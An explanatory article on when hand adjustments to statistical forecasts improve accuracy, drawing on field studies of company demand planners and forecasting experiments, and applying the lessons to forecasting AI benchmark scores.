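# Judgmental adjustment of statistical forecasts, and what it teaches about predicting AI benchmark scores

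## Baselines, adjustments and benchmark scores

Judgmental adjustment is the practice of changing a statistical model's forecast by hand. Companies do it when they plan their stock, and central banks do it when they forecast growth and inflation. Anyone who forecasts the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) from a chart of past results must also decide whether to adjust the forecast. Suppose a line through past scores on an AI test reaches 60% at the end of next year, while a forecaster who follows the field expects 65%. Whether to raise the forecast to 65% depends on what the forecaster knows that the past scores don't reflect, and on how well such adjustments have turned out before.

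The 60% is the baseline forecast, the figure that a fixed rule or statistical model gives before anyone changes it. The adjustment is the final forecast minus the baseline, here +5 percentage points. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) defines adjustments to company sales forecasts the same way, with an adjustment of zero when the experts accept the software's figure. The adjuster is usually a planner or a committee, but *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent revises the baseline and must support each change with evidence.

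The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which uses the latest value as the prediction for the target date. It can be surprisingly hard to beat. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, reports that some researchers consider it the best available forecast of crude oil prices, though numerous recent studies have improved on it. For a rising series, the more natural baseline is a trend fit, a line or curve fitted to past values and extended to the target date. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to AI test scores because a percentage score cannot exceed 100.

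Extra information is knowledge that bears on the outcome but is missing from the model's data. In companies, the standard example is next month's sales promotion. For an AI test, it might be a result that a laboratory has announced but the chart does not yet include, or a batch of wrong answers in the marking key, which would keep every system below 100%. The release of new models before the target date does not count unless a release is unusually early or strong, because past releases produced the trend and the fit already allows for more at the usual pace. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a textbook section, advises forecasters to adjust only when they have important extra information. However, Kerkkanen and Huiskonen worked through the probabilities in a demand-forecasting case and found situations in which contextual information could not improve accuracy.

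### What a benchmark forecast is a forecast of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that researchers give to different AI systems to compare them. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the percentage the system gets right. The state of the art is the best score any system has recorded on the benchmark by a given date. Forecasting the state of the art at the end of next year therefore means predicting the highest score among all systems with recorded results by then, including some that do not exist yet.

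A benchmark's record score cannot fall unless someone withdraws or corrects a result, so the no-change forecast is a floor, and adjusting it downward is a mistake. The record may also stay the same for months and then jump when a laboratory publishes a higher score, so a smooth curve will be wrong on most days even if it gets the average rate of improvement right.

Forecasts also depend on the wording of the question, such as whether it counts results that a company reports about its own system, and whether the system may use tools or make several attempts. Two forecasters who assume different rules can easily end up five points apart without disagreeing about AI.

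### When an adjustment helps

Write b for the baseline, y for the outcome and e = y − b for the baseline's error, so that e is positive when the baseline was too low. (*Error measures*, a textbook chapter on forecast accuracy, subtracts the other way round, and usage varies.) An adjustment a turns the forecast into b + a and leaves an error of e − a. It has helped if the new error is smaller in size than the old one:

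|e − a| < |e|

Squaring both sides and cancelling e² gives a² < 2ae, or a(a − 2e) < 0, which holds only when a lies between 0 and 2e. The adjustment, a, therefore has to be in the right direction and less than twice the size of the perfect adjustment, e.

Changing a forecast from 60 to 65 makes it more accurate if the outcome is above the midpoint, 62.5, and less accurate if it is below. The forecaster therefore needs only good grounds for thinking that the outcome will be above 62.5, and does not have to be confident of 65.

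Now let the baseline be 60 and the outcome 70, so that e = 10 and any adjustment between 0 and +20 helps.

| Adjustment | Final forecast | Remaining error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| +5 | 65 | +5 | 5 | 25 |
| +25 | 85 | −15 | 15 | 225 |
| −5 | 55 | +15 | 15 | 225 |

By the definitions in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the +5 is an under-adjustment, the +25 is an over-adjustment and the −5 is an adjustment in the wrong direction. An over-adjustment can still improve a forecast, and one of +15 would have halved the error here. An adjustment in the wrong direction always adds its full size to the absolute error, so the −5 increases the error as much as the +25 does. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example from sales in which the statistical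 forecast is 600 units, a planner raises it to 650, and customers buy 580. The adjustment increases the error from 20 units to 70.

A trend fitted to benchmark records sometimes forecasts a score below the current record. Raising the forecast to the current record cannot make it less accurate, because the outcome will be at least that high. The adjustment is therefore positive and no larger than e, the amount by which the original forecast falls short of the outcome.

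### The fraction worth keeping

Nobody knows e in advance, so the test for a single adjustment is of little use until the outcome is in. A forecaster can, however, look at how a whole run of past adjustments did. With E standing for the average over all the forecasts, the mean squared error changes by

E[(e − a)²] − E[e²] = E[a²] − 2E[ae]

The term E[a²] is the price of adjusting at all. It is positive whatever the forecaster knows, and it grows with the square of the adjustments. Against it stands 2E[ae], which is positive only if the adjustments tend to go up where the baseline was too low and down where it was too high. Adjusting lowers the mean squared error only if

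E[ae] / E[a²] > 1/2

The same ratio is also the fraction of each adjustment worth keeping. If the forecaster had applied a fraction λ of each one, the mean squared error would have been E[e²] − 2λE[ae] + λ²E[a²], which is lowest at λ = E[ae]/E[a²]. If the ratio is 1, the adjustments were the right size on average. If it is above 1, they were too small, and if it is zero or below, they were better left out. If it is between 0 and 1/2, the full adjustments made the forecasts worse, but applying a small enough fraction of them would have made the forecasts better.

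Take the adjustments in the table as three separate forecasts, each with a baseline error of 10. The products ae are 50, 250 and −50, which sum to 250; the squares a² are 25, 625 and 25, which sum to 675. The fraction worth keeping is 250/675, or about 0.37. That is below one half, and the mean squared error duly rises from 100 to 158. Had the forecaster kept 37% of each change, it would have fallen to 69. (Three forecasts are far too few to guide a fourth, of course. A usable fraction needs a long record, and it has to come from forecasts made before the ones it corrects.)

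Statisticians estimate this ratio with regression. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) describes a regression of one forecast's error on the gap between that forecast and a rival. If the first forecast is the baseline and the rival is the adjusted forecast, the gap is the adjustment and the slope is the fraction worth keeping. The equation also has a constant, which captures any steady bias in the baseline, so the slope matches the simple ratio only when the constant is zero. *Encompassing Test*, the documentation of a statistical software package, writes the equation as a weighted average. Keeping 37% of an adjustment means giving the adjusted forecast a weight of 37% and the baseline 63%. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) says that one forecast "encompasses" another when it should get all the weight.

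Estimates of the fraction of an adjustment worth keeping vary a good deal. For three manufacturers, Fildes and colleagues estimated about 0.45 for upward adjustments and 0.99 for downward ones, so planners could keep nearly all of a cut but less than half of a rise. Davydenko and colleagues, using data from a distributor of consumer goods, report that a straight-line fit would keep very close to half. They also found that the relation between adjustment and error was curved, so a single fraction for adjustments of every size is at best an approximation.

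The algebra also shows why adjustments should draw on extra information. If the baseline has already extracted everything useful from the past data, its errors are unrelated to anything in those data. A forecaster who sees only the same data will then make adjustments with an E[ae] of about zero, which increase the expected squared error by about E[a²].

This argument is weaker when the baseline is poor. In the experiment reported in *Graphical adjustment of statistical forecasts* (1989), twelve people adjusted forecasts of artificial series for which the experimenters knew the best possible forecast. The adjustments had little effect when the baseline was nearly optimal and improved accuracy when it was not. OTexts advises against trying to correct a pattern that the model seems to have missed, because people tend to see patterns in noise. The experiment is weak evidence against that advice,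 since it had only twelve participants and used artificial data. Still, a trend fitted to a handful of benchmark records may well be a poor baseline, and people may be able to improve on it by eye.

### Small adjustments

A single small adjustment can do little harm or good, because an adjustment of size s changes a forecast's absolute error by at most s. A one-point adjustment to a benchmark forecast, for example, can raise or lower its absolute error by at most one point.

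Suppose a forecaster makes many adjustments of size s, and a share p of them point the right way. Each wrong one adds s to the absolute error, and each right one removes s, or less if it overshoots. On average, then, the absolute error changes by at least (1 − 2p)s. If only half the adjustments point the right way, the forecaster can at best break even, and any overshooting increases the average error. Success rates around or below half are realistic. Fildes and colleagues found that the smaller upward adjustments pointed the right way 55% of the time at the manufacturers and 36% at a retailer. At 55%, adjusting reduces the average error by at most 10% of the adjustment's size, and at 36% it increases the error by at least 28% of that size.

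Changing a forecast by a points in a random direction raises its squared error by a² on average, so a one-point change adds 1 squared point and a ten-point change adds 100. For small changes, the main loss may be the forecaster's time.

### Measuring accuracy

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. For benchmark scores it is measured in percentage points. The three adjusted forecasts in the table have a mean absolute error of 11.7 points, against 10 for the baseline. The gap is proportionally much larger under squared error, 158 against 100, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

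The two measures also reward different forecasts. As *Error measures* explains, the mean of a forecaster's distribution minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The difference matters when a quantity moves in jumps. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the record will rise by 2 points and a 20% chance that it will rise by 15, the median rise is 2 points and the mean is 4.6. The forecaster should report the mean if scored on squared error and the median if scored on absolute error.

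Studies of companies often divide each absolute error by the outcome and average the results, which gives the mean absolute percentage error. This allows comparison between products that sell in tens and products that sell in thousands, but it treats high and low forecasts unequally. Forecasting 10 when the outcome is 8 gives an error of 25%, while forecasting 8 when the outcome is 10 gives only 20%. Always forecasting 2 for the roll of a die gives a lower mean percentage error (52%) than forecasting the true average of 3.5 (71%). Davydenko and colleagues warn that the measure magnifies the errors of upward adjustments in particular, since those errors tend to occur when sales are low.

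These figures mean little without a comparison. A forecaster's relative error is their mean absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast on the same questions. It is below 1 if the forecaster did better.

Many forecasters give a range or a full probability distribution instead of a single number. An 80% interval ought to contain the outcome about 80% of the time, which can be checked only over a long series of questions. Even then, a forecaster could reach 80% coverage by giving four absurdly wide intervals and one tiny one. The pinball loss addresses this by scoring each end of the interval separately. If a forecaster names 75 as the value the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for an outcome of 70 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for an outcome of 80.

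For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the record will reach 65% by the date, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Because this is a squared error, the rule about the fraction worth keeping also applies to changes in probabilities. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is perfect on both, but the logarithmic score rises faster as a wrong forecast becomes more confident. If the event fails to happen, moving from 90% to 99% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 and doubles the logarithmic score, from 2.3 to 4.6. According to the documentation of scoringutils, a software package for scoring forecasts, the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more strongly than underconfidence.

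When a forecast is a full distribution over possible benchmark scores, the logarithmic score uses the probability density at the actual result. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, and it equals the absolute error when all the probability is on one number.

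## Product demand forecasts adjusted by company planners

To estimate how much of an adjustment to keep, forecasters need a long record of baselines, adjustments and outcomes, which companies that stock hundreds of products can build within a year or two. Much of the later research builds on *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it, and planners did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it. The difference between raising and lowering has held up well in later research. The effect of size is much less certain, and data from another company show the opposite.

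### The four companies

Fildes and colleagues reported in their 2006 working paper on the same companies that the retailer supplied most of the forecasts, but its planners adjusted few of them.

| Company | Forecasts made | Products | Forecasts | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Monthly | 213 | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | Monthly | 296 | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | Monthly | 244 | 2,803 | 61% |
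| Retailer, first product group | Weekly | 191 | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | Weekly | 592 | 43,340 | 8% |

At the start of each month or week, software produced a baseline forecast for every product from its past sales. It typically used a form of exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent sales count most. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the baselines and agree on final figures, using promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news from customers. Promotions were the main reason for adjustments at every company except the pharmaceutical one. According to Fildes and Goodwin, that company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. The retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, which is probably why they left most forecasts unchanged.

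Planners made bigger changes when they raised a forecast than when they cut one. At the manufacturers, the median rise was 20% of the baseline and the median cut was 14%. At the retailer, the median rise was 33% and the median cut was 27%. All the forecasts were for one period ahead, and the researchers left out products with sales or baselines below 10 units.

### Raising and lowering forecasts

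Across the 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners adjusted, the mean absolute percentage error fell by 3.6 points, from about 37% to 34%. Across the retailer's 5,458 it rose from about 36% to 49%. Rises and cuts had very different results, however. (The means in the table exclude the most extreme 2% of errors.)

| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Mean error, baseline | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, baseline | Median error, adjusted |
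|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The retailer's planners doubled the error when they raised a forecast, but they were often not trying to forecast sales. Fildes and Goodwin describe how a planner might raise a baseline of 500 units to 550 because that much stock would cover all but an extreme week, then record 550 as the forecast. A figure chosen that way ought to exceed sales most of the time. These increases are therefore weak evidence that planners are optimistic, though they do show how errors can grow when a company never defines what it is forecasting.

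The manufacturers' planners said they aimed for accuracy, so their results are more informative. When they raised a forecast, the median error fell but the mean error rose, which suggests that a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. The mean error of their raised forecasts was about the same as the no-change forecast's 39.8% on the same products.

The planners were good at choosing which forecasts to raise, but they raised them too far. These forecasts were too low by a median of 9.8% of sales before the adjustment and too high by 9.4% after it. The increases were about twice as large as they should have been, which fits the earlier estimate that only 45% of each increase was worth keeping. The forecasts they lowered went from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low. At the retailer, however, the forecasts that planners raised had a median error of zero before adjustment,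 so a typical increase had no error to correct.

Upward adjustments were also in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, 34% against 28% of the time at the manufacturers and 51% against 21% at the retailer. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, which sales and marketing staff may well encourage when they have a promotion to sell. They also considered whether planners had expected an increase too early. If so, a second upward adjustment in the following period should usually have been right, but at the manufacturers 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction.

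Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if the three manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments, adjusting would have reduced the mean percentage error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. The first figure overstates the benefit of such a rule, because it is the average gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Over all 7,405 forecasts, with the raised ones left at their baselines, the gain would have been about 9 points. That is still more than double the actual gain, but this error measure is biased against upward adjustments.

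### A fairer measure

Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 150. If customers buy 200, the error shrinks by 50 units and the percentage error falls from 50% to 25%. If customers buy 50, the error grows by 50 units but the percentage error rises from 100% to 200%, so the bad outcome counts four times as much as the good one. If the planner instead cuts the forecast from 100 to 50, the weights are reversed, because a cut reduces the error when sales are low. The error again changes by 50 units either way, but the percentage error falls by 100 points if customers buy 50 and rises by only 25 points if they buy 200.

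Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, proposed a measure that avoids dividing by sales. For each product i, take the mean absolute error of the adjusted forecasts and divide it by the mean absolute error of the baselines for the same periods:

rᵢ = MAE of adjusted forecasts / MAE of baselines

A value of 0.8 means that adjusting removed a fifth of the error for that product. The average relative mean absolute error, or AvgRelMAE, is the geometric mean of these ratios across m products, with each product weighted by its number of forecasts nᵢ:

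AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

The geometric mean matters because the figures are ratios. If planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, with the same number of forecasts for each, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the adjustments look harmful, but their geometric mean is 1 because the halving and the doubling cancel out.

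Davydenko and Fildes applied the measure to a longer record from the household-products manufacturer, with 4,779 adjustments to forecasts made between March 2004 and July 2007.

| Adjustments | Mean percentage error, baseline | Mean percentage error, adjusted | AvgRelMAE | Share that improved the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 31.0% | 40.6% | 0.96 | 53.5% |
| Lowered | 48.7% | 30.1% | 0.71 | 66.1% |
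| All | 34.5% | 37.2% | 0.90 | 57.1% |

Adjusting the forecasts increased this company's percentage error but reduced its error on the relative measure by 10%, and even the upward adjustments helped slightly on that measure. Davydenko and colleagues had found a similar difference between the two kinds of measure at a consumer-goods distributor. Upward adjustments there left the mean percentage error unchanged at 26%, but they reduced the error by about 12% on a logarithmic version of the relative measure. Downward adjustments reduced it by about 20%.

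Whether upward adjustments do harm depends heavily on the error measure. But they did less good than downward adjustments even under the relative measure, and they also went in the wrong direction more often, a comparison that does not rely on percentage errors.

The relative measure gives a product that sells in tens the same weight as one that sells in thousands, so it is a poor guide to financial impact. It can also be biased when a product has only a few forecasts. It is still the more relevant of the two measures for forecasting AI benchmark scores, because errors in those forecasts are already in percentage points and don't need to be divided by the outcome.

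### Large and small adjustments

Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments in each direction at the median size and counted how often each half pointed the right way.

| Adjustments | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

The larger half of the adjustments did better in every row. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large adjustments only when they have reliable information about a coming event, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small adjustments are more often tweaks, or hedges by planners who don't trust what they have heard.

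If that is right, the size of an adjustment is only a proxy for the quality of the planner's information, which the researchers could not measure. Their data therefore cannot show that a planner would do better to make a larger adjustment based on the same information.

Part of the effect of adjustment size is arithmetic. If 74% of adjustments of a given size are in the right direction, they can reduce the average error by at most 48% of that size. If 55% are, the limit is 10%. The same percentage is more units for a large adjustment than for a small one, so large adjustments can produce larger average gains even if planners make them no more skilfully.

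Fildes and colleagues found that the bias in the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the adjustment, so the more important planners thought information was, the more they overweighted it. Davydenko and colleagues found the same pattern for both increases and cuts at a second consumer-goods company. Optimism cannot explain the excessive cuts, which are overreactions.

Fildes and colleagues tested whether companies could improve their forecasts by forbidding small adjustments. In the later part of each company's data, they cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments. At the manufacturers, the mean percentage error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for raised forecasts and from 29.8% to 36.0% for lowered ones. At the retailer, it barely changed for raised forecasts and rose from 23.6% to 27.0% for lowered ones. Some of the median errors fell, but overall the results are poor support for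 a ban.

In *On the accuracy of judgmental interventions on forecasting support systems*, Nikolopoulos, Lawrence and colleagues (2005) studied 44 fast-selling products at a British supplier and found that adjustments helped most when they were conservative, went in the right direction and did not overshoot. Planners can choose only the first of these in advance, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule that larger adjustments are better.

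### A pharmaceutical company where large adjustments did worse

The main evidence against the size finding comes from data that Franses and Legerstee introduced in *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009). The data cover 1,101 pharmaceutical products, or stock-keeping units (SKUs), in 37 countries over 25 months. Software chose a statistical method for each product and produced a baseline forecast. The 50 managers responsible for the forecasts then changed about 90% of the baselines, according to *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024).

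In 2010 Franses and Legerstee asked whether these changes had helped. They found that the managers' forecasts beat the model's in only 43% of cases, averaged over countries and product categories, and concluded that the managers did no better than the model. Davydenko and Fildes object to their use of the root mean square percentage error, which squares percentage errors and so worsens the distortion from low sales.

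The objection is fair, but the result still holds. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) applied the AvgRelMAE to more than 18,000 adjustments for the 774 products with complete records. The value was 1.021, which means that adjusting increased the error by about 2%. Adjustments below the median size made almost no difference (0.999). Those between the median and the 75th percentile increased the error by 1%, and the largest quarter increased it by 7%.

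Petropoulos and colleagues also examined what managers did after an adjustment went badly wrong. They divided each adjustment by the error it should have corrected, β = a/e, so a perfect adjustment scores 1 and one in the wrong direction scores below zero. They defined a "big loss" as a β below −1 or above 3, which means the adjustment more than doubled the baseline's error. About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses.

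After a big loss, meaning an adjustment that more than doubled the error, managers tended to make larger adjustments the following month and to repeat the mistake. A manager who had forecast far too high was more likely to raise the next forecast again than to lower it. By the counts in the paper, about 33% of the adjustments that followed a big loss produced another big loss, compared with 23% of other adjustments. In the abstract of a conference talk, Fildes and Goodwin also list a large error in the previous forecast among the things that prompt planners to adjust.

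The next table gives the AvgRelMAE by size of adjustment and by what had happened the month before.

| Size of adjustment | After a moderate gain or loss | After a large wrong-direction adjustment | After a very large overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.989 | 1.052 | 1.009 |
| Large | 0.981 | 1.144 | 1.119 |
| Very large | 0.997 | 1.331 | 1.331 |

After an ordinary month, adjustments helped slightly, regardless of size. After a big loss, adjustments increased error, and the increase grew steeply with their size, reaching 33% for the largest. These managers apparently had bad information or misread good information, and the more they relied on it, the worse they did. If the company had kept the model's forecast after every big loss, its overall result would have been 1% better than the model's instead of 2% worse.

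The researchers considered more charitable explanations, but the data fit them poorly. If managers were repeatedly raising forecasts because running out of a drug is worse than holding too much of it, the adjustments should have been steady, moderate rises, but many were cuts. If managers were predicting a real change in sales too early, the baseline should have missed badly when the change arrived, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual.

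There are two reasons to be cautious about the claim that a big loss changes a manager's behaviour. First, β depends on the baseline's error as well as the adjustment. If the baseline is wrong by one unit and the manager moves it by four, that counts as a big loss, even though it is too small for anyone in the company to notice. Second, the tests of repeated losses pooled all the products. If managers had poor information about some products throughout the two years, big losses on those products would come in runs even if managers did not react to the previous month's loss. Whether or not a big loss changes behaviour, a manager whose last adjustment did serious damage has good reason to distrust the next one.

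The pharmaceutical results and the four-company results are compatible if large adjustments help a lot where planners mostly have sound information and do a lot of harm where they don't. In that case, making an adjustment bigger would not by itself make the forecast more accurate.

### Why planners adjust without extra information

Some planners adjust forecasts to meet a target such as a service level, which is the chance a company wants of having enough stock to meet demand. Consumer-goods companies typically set it well above 50%. Service levels should affect how much a company orders, not how much demand it forecasts. But Fahimnia and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment, mostly with experienced forecasters, that high service levels encouraged people to forecast too high during promotions. The pharmaceutical company among the original four also preferred to over-forecast.

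Office politics can bias forecasts upward or downward. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 study of product managers at a large multinational, in which 92% of forecasters thought that politics influenced their forecasts. They also cite a survey of American companies in which 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and British evidence of an even split. So widespread a preference for low forecasts is hard to explain by natural optimism alone. The bias in a company's forecasts seems likely to depend partly on which mistake gets people into trouble.

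Planners also find patterns in noise. Fildes and Goodwin watched people in review meetings study the latest movements in sales with "forensic intensity" while often ignoring older data. In their example of how people explain such movements, sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and customers hadn't done so the year before because interest rates were high. Since people can explain either outcome this way, these explanations don't help them predict what sales will do next.

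When planners adjusted in the same direction as the most recent change in sales, they reduced the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall. Adjusting against the recent change made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event that prompted the adjustment had already begun to affect sales, in which case the planners knew about something that the baseline forecast did not yet reflect.

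Another motive is the wish to show control. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that managers adjust forecasts from a black box to gain a sense of ownership over them. Fildes and Goodwin describe planners who seemed to tweak forecasts just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early and accept the later ones as they tire. This is only an anecdote, but if it is true, much of the adjusting had little to do with information, because the order of an agenda has nothing to do with sales.

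Poor baselines gave planners a better reason to intervene. The companies had not tuned their software properly, and some fitted their models to only three years of data, or even six months. For the products that the retailer's planners adjusted, the no-change forecast was more accurate on average than either the baseline or the planners' final figure. The baselines that the manufacturers' planners left alone had a mean error of 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for the no-change forecast. The medians favour the baseline, which suggests that a few very inaccurate baselines account for the difference. The planners could have caught those by comparing each baseline with the latest sales figure.

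The planners had little chance to learn from their past adjustments. The software did not show past errors clearly. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but the planners could not use their notes to explain old adjustments to the researchers. Other planners do seem to respond to feedback. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Legerstee and Franses (2014), who found that explicit feedback on performance led to more accurate forecasts.

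### Models that remove the bias

Fildes and colleagues tried to correct the adjustments statistically. In the simpler of their two main models, the corrected forecast is a weighted sum of the baseline b and the adjustment a:

corrected forecast = λ₁b + λ₂a

The weight λ₂ corresponds to the fraction of the adjustment worth keeping, while λ₁ corrects for a baseline that is too high or too low. A fuller version of the model also included the latest sales figure and the planner's last error. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each company and for upward and downward adjustments, because planners used good and bad news so differently. They fitted the models on roughly the first 80% of each company's data and tested the simpler one on the rest. The table shows mean percentage errors in the test period.

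| Forecasts | Baseline | Adjusted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners had raised forecasts, the model did little more than remove the error they had added. The corrected forecasts had about the same mean error as the baseline, although their median error was lower, at 18.9% against 21.0%. The forecasts they had lowered needed almost no correction. The retailer's forecasts improved most, presumably because the model removed the stock margins that planners had been adding.

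Percentage errors favor any method that lowers forecasts, so these gains may be somewhat exaggerated. Davydenko and colleagues tested a correction using the relative measure, which does not have this bias. They predicted the error that remained after an adjustment from the size of the adjustment, using the curve βA^γ, where A is the adjustment divided by the baseline's usual error for that product, and β and γ are constants fitted separately for rises and cuts. In later data that they had not used for fitting, the planners' forecasts had an error about 7% below the baseline's, and the corrected forecasts had one about 16% below. The correction therefore more than doubled the benefit of adjusting.

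Both methods need thousands of past adjustments and assume that planners will keep behaving the same way. Fildes and colleagues point out that planners who know about the correction may put less effort into their judgments or exaggerate them to compensate. Training could also change the planners' bias, which would make the old weights wrong.

### Field evidence since 2020

The broadest test so far is *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which applied one method of analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments typically helped, particularly when they were large, so the earlier finding about size holds best for them. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them here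 too.

Results differed greatly among the six data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, report that adjustments improved accuracy in 16.5% to 84.4% of cases, depending on the data set. They do not define these percentages, which are probably shares of products. With a range that wide, a company can learn very little from the average about whether its own planners are helping, and would have to check its own records.

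Fahimnia and colleagues also summarise field studies from the 2010s with similar findings. Trapero and co-authors (2013) studied a manufacturing company's promotions, for which planners have extra information, and found that adjustments could help but were often too large. Broeke and co-authors (2019) found that planners made larger and more positive adjustments as the date of sale approached. These adjustments did not consistently improve accuracy, even though the planners' information should have been improving.

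Syntetos and co-authors found in 2010 that adjusting demand forecasts reduced inventory costs as well as errors. But *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, found that greater accuracy does not necessarily increase profit. The effect of adjustments on profit varied with a product's margin, its life-cycle stage and the size of its supplier.

The 2025 analysis also found only weak evidence that planners were using relevant information the algorithm lacked, which is the usual justification for letting them adjust forecasts. Planners seemed instead to be responding to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales.

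## Experiments in which forecasters were handed a forecast

Researchers cannot tell from company records whether a planner misread good information or relied on bad information. In an experiment, the researcher generates the sales history, decides how much a promotion will raise sales and chooses which facts participants see, and so roughly knows the best forecast and can measure how far participants depart from it.

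### The weight people give a supplied forecast

In the simplest design, people make a forecast of their own, see a statistical one and then revise. Write h for the person's first guess and m for the model's forecast. If the final forecast gives a weight w to the first guess, it equals

wh + (1 − w)m = m + w(h − m)

The gap h − m is the adjustment the person would make if they ignored the model, so w is the fraction of that adjustment they keep. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the mean squared error is lowest at

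w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₕ²)

where σₘ and σₕ are the typical errors (root mean squares) of the model and the person. If the model is typically off by 5 units and the person by 10, the best weight on the person's guess is 25/125, or 20%. The combined forecast then has a typical error of 4.5, slightly better than the model alone. With equal weights the error is 5.6, which is worse than the model alone. The person breaks even at a weight of 40%.

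The best weight on the person's guess is probably below 20%, because a person and a model that use the same sales history will often err in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in this example falls to zero.

*Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995) reports three experiments that gave participants statistical forecasts of varying reliability. Participants gave too much weight to their own forecasts, and this tendency became stronger over time. A decision-support tool did not improve their performance. Whether revising helped depended on how reliable the model was and whether the series was seasonal.

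Company planners, by contrast, usually see the baseline before they have a figure of their own, which may pull their forecast towards it. Experiments on promotions are closer to their situation.

### Forecasting a promotion

A statistical method is good at continuing a regular pattern, and a person can allow for occasional events that the method doesn't account for. It therefore makes sense to leave the statistical forecast alone in ordinary periods and adjust it only when an event is coming. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, tested whether people work this way. They varied the complexity and noise of the series, the cue that signalled an event, and whether and how participants saw a statistical forecast. Participants changed the statistical forecasts when these were highly reliable and ignored them when they would have made an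 ideal starting point. Seeing the forecasts still improved accuracy under some conditions.

*Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) reports that, in promotion periods, participants looked for the most similar past promotion and used its sales as their forecast. This produces errors when ordinary sales have changed since then. Suppose the earlier promotion lifted sales from 220 units to 330, and ordinary sales have since fallen to 200. Copying the old figure gives 330, while applying the same 50% rise to the current baseline gives 300. Participants did not copy the earlier promotion in very noisy series, where random movements hid it.

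Goodwin and Fildes had shown participants the baseline and asked for a forecast, but an explicit request to adjust the baseline might have drawn more attention to it. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal made that request in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019). They analysed the forecasts of 112 students with some training in forecasting, who played the part of a forecaster at a supermarket supplier. For each of 12 products, the students saw 24 periods of sales, including one past promotion, and a baseline for the next period, which would also have a promotion. They knew that promotions at this supermarket raised sales by 50% on average.

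The screen also showed up to four written reasons to expect a better or worse result than usual. One was that the company was spending over £1 million, double the normal amount, and another was that it had failed to get a celebrity endorsement. The reasons sounded plausible but had no effect on the simulated sales, so adding 50% every time was close to the best the students could do.

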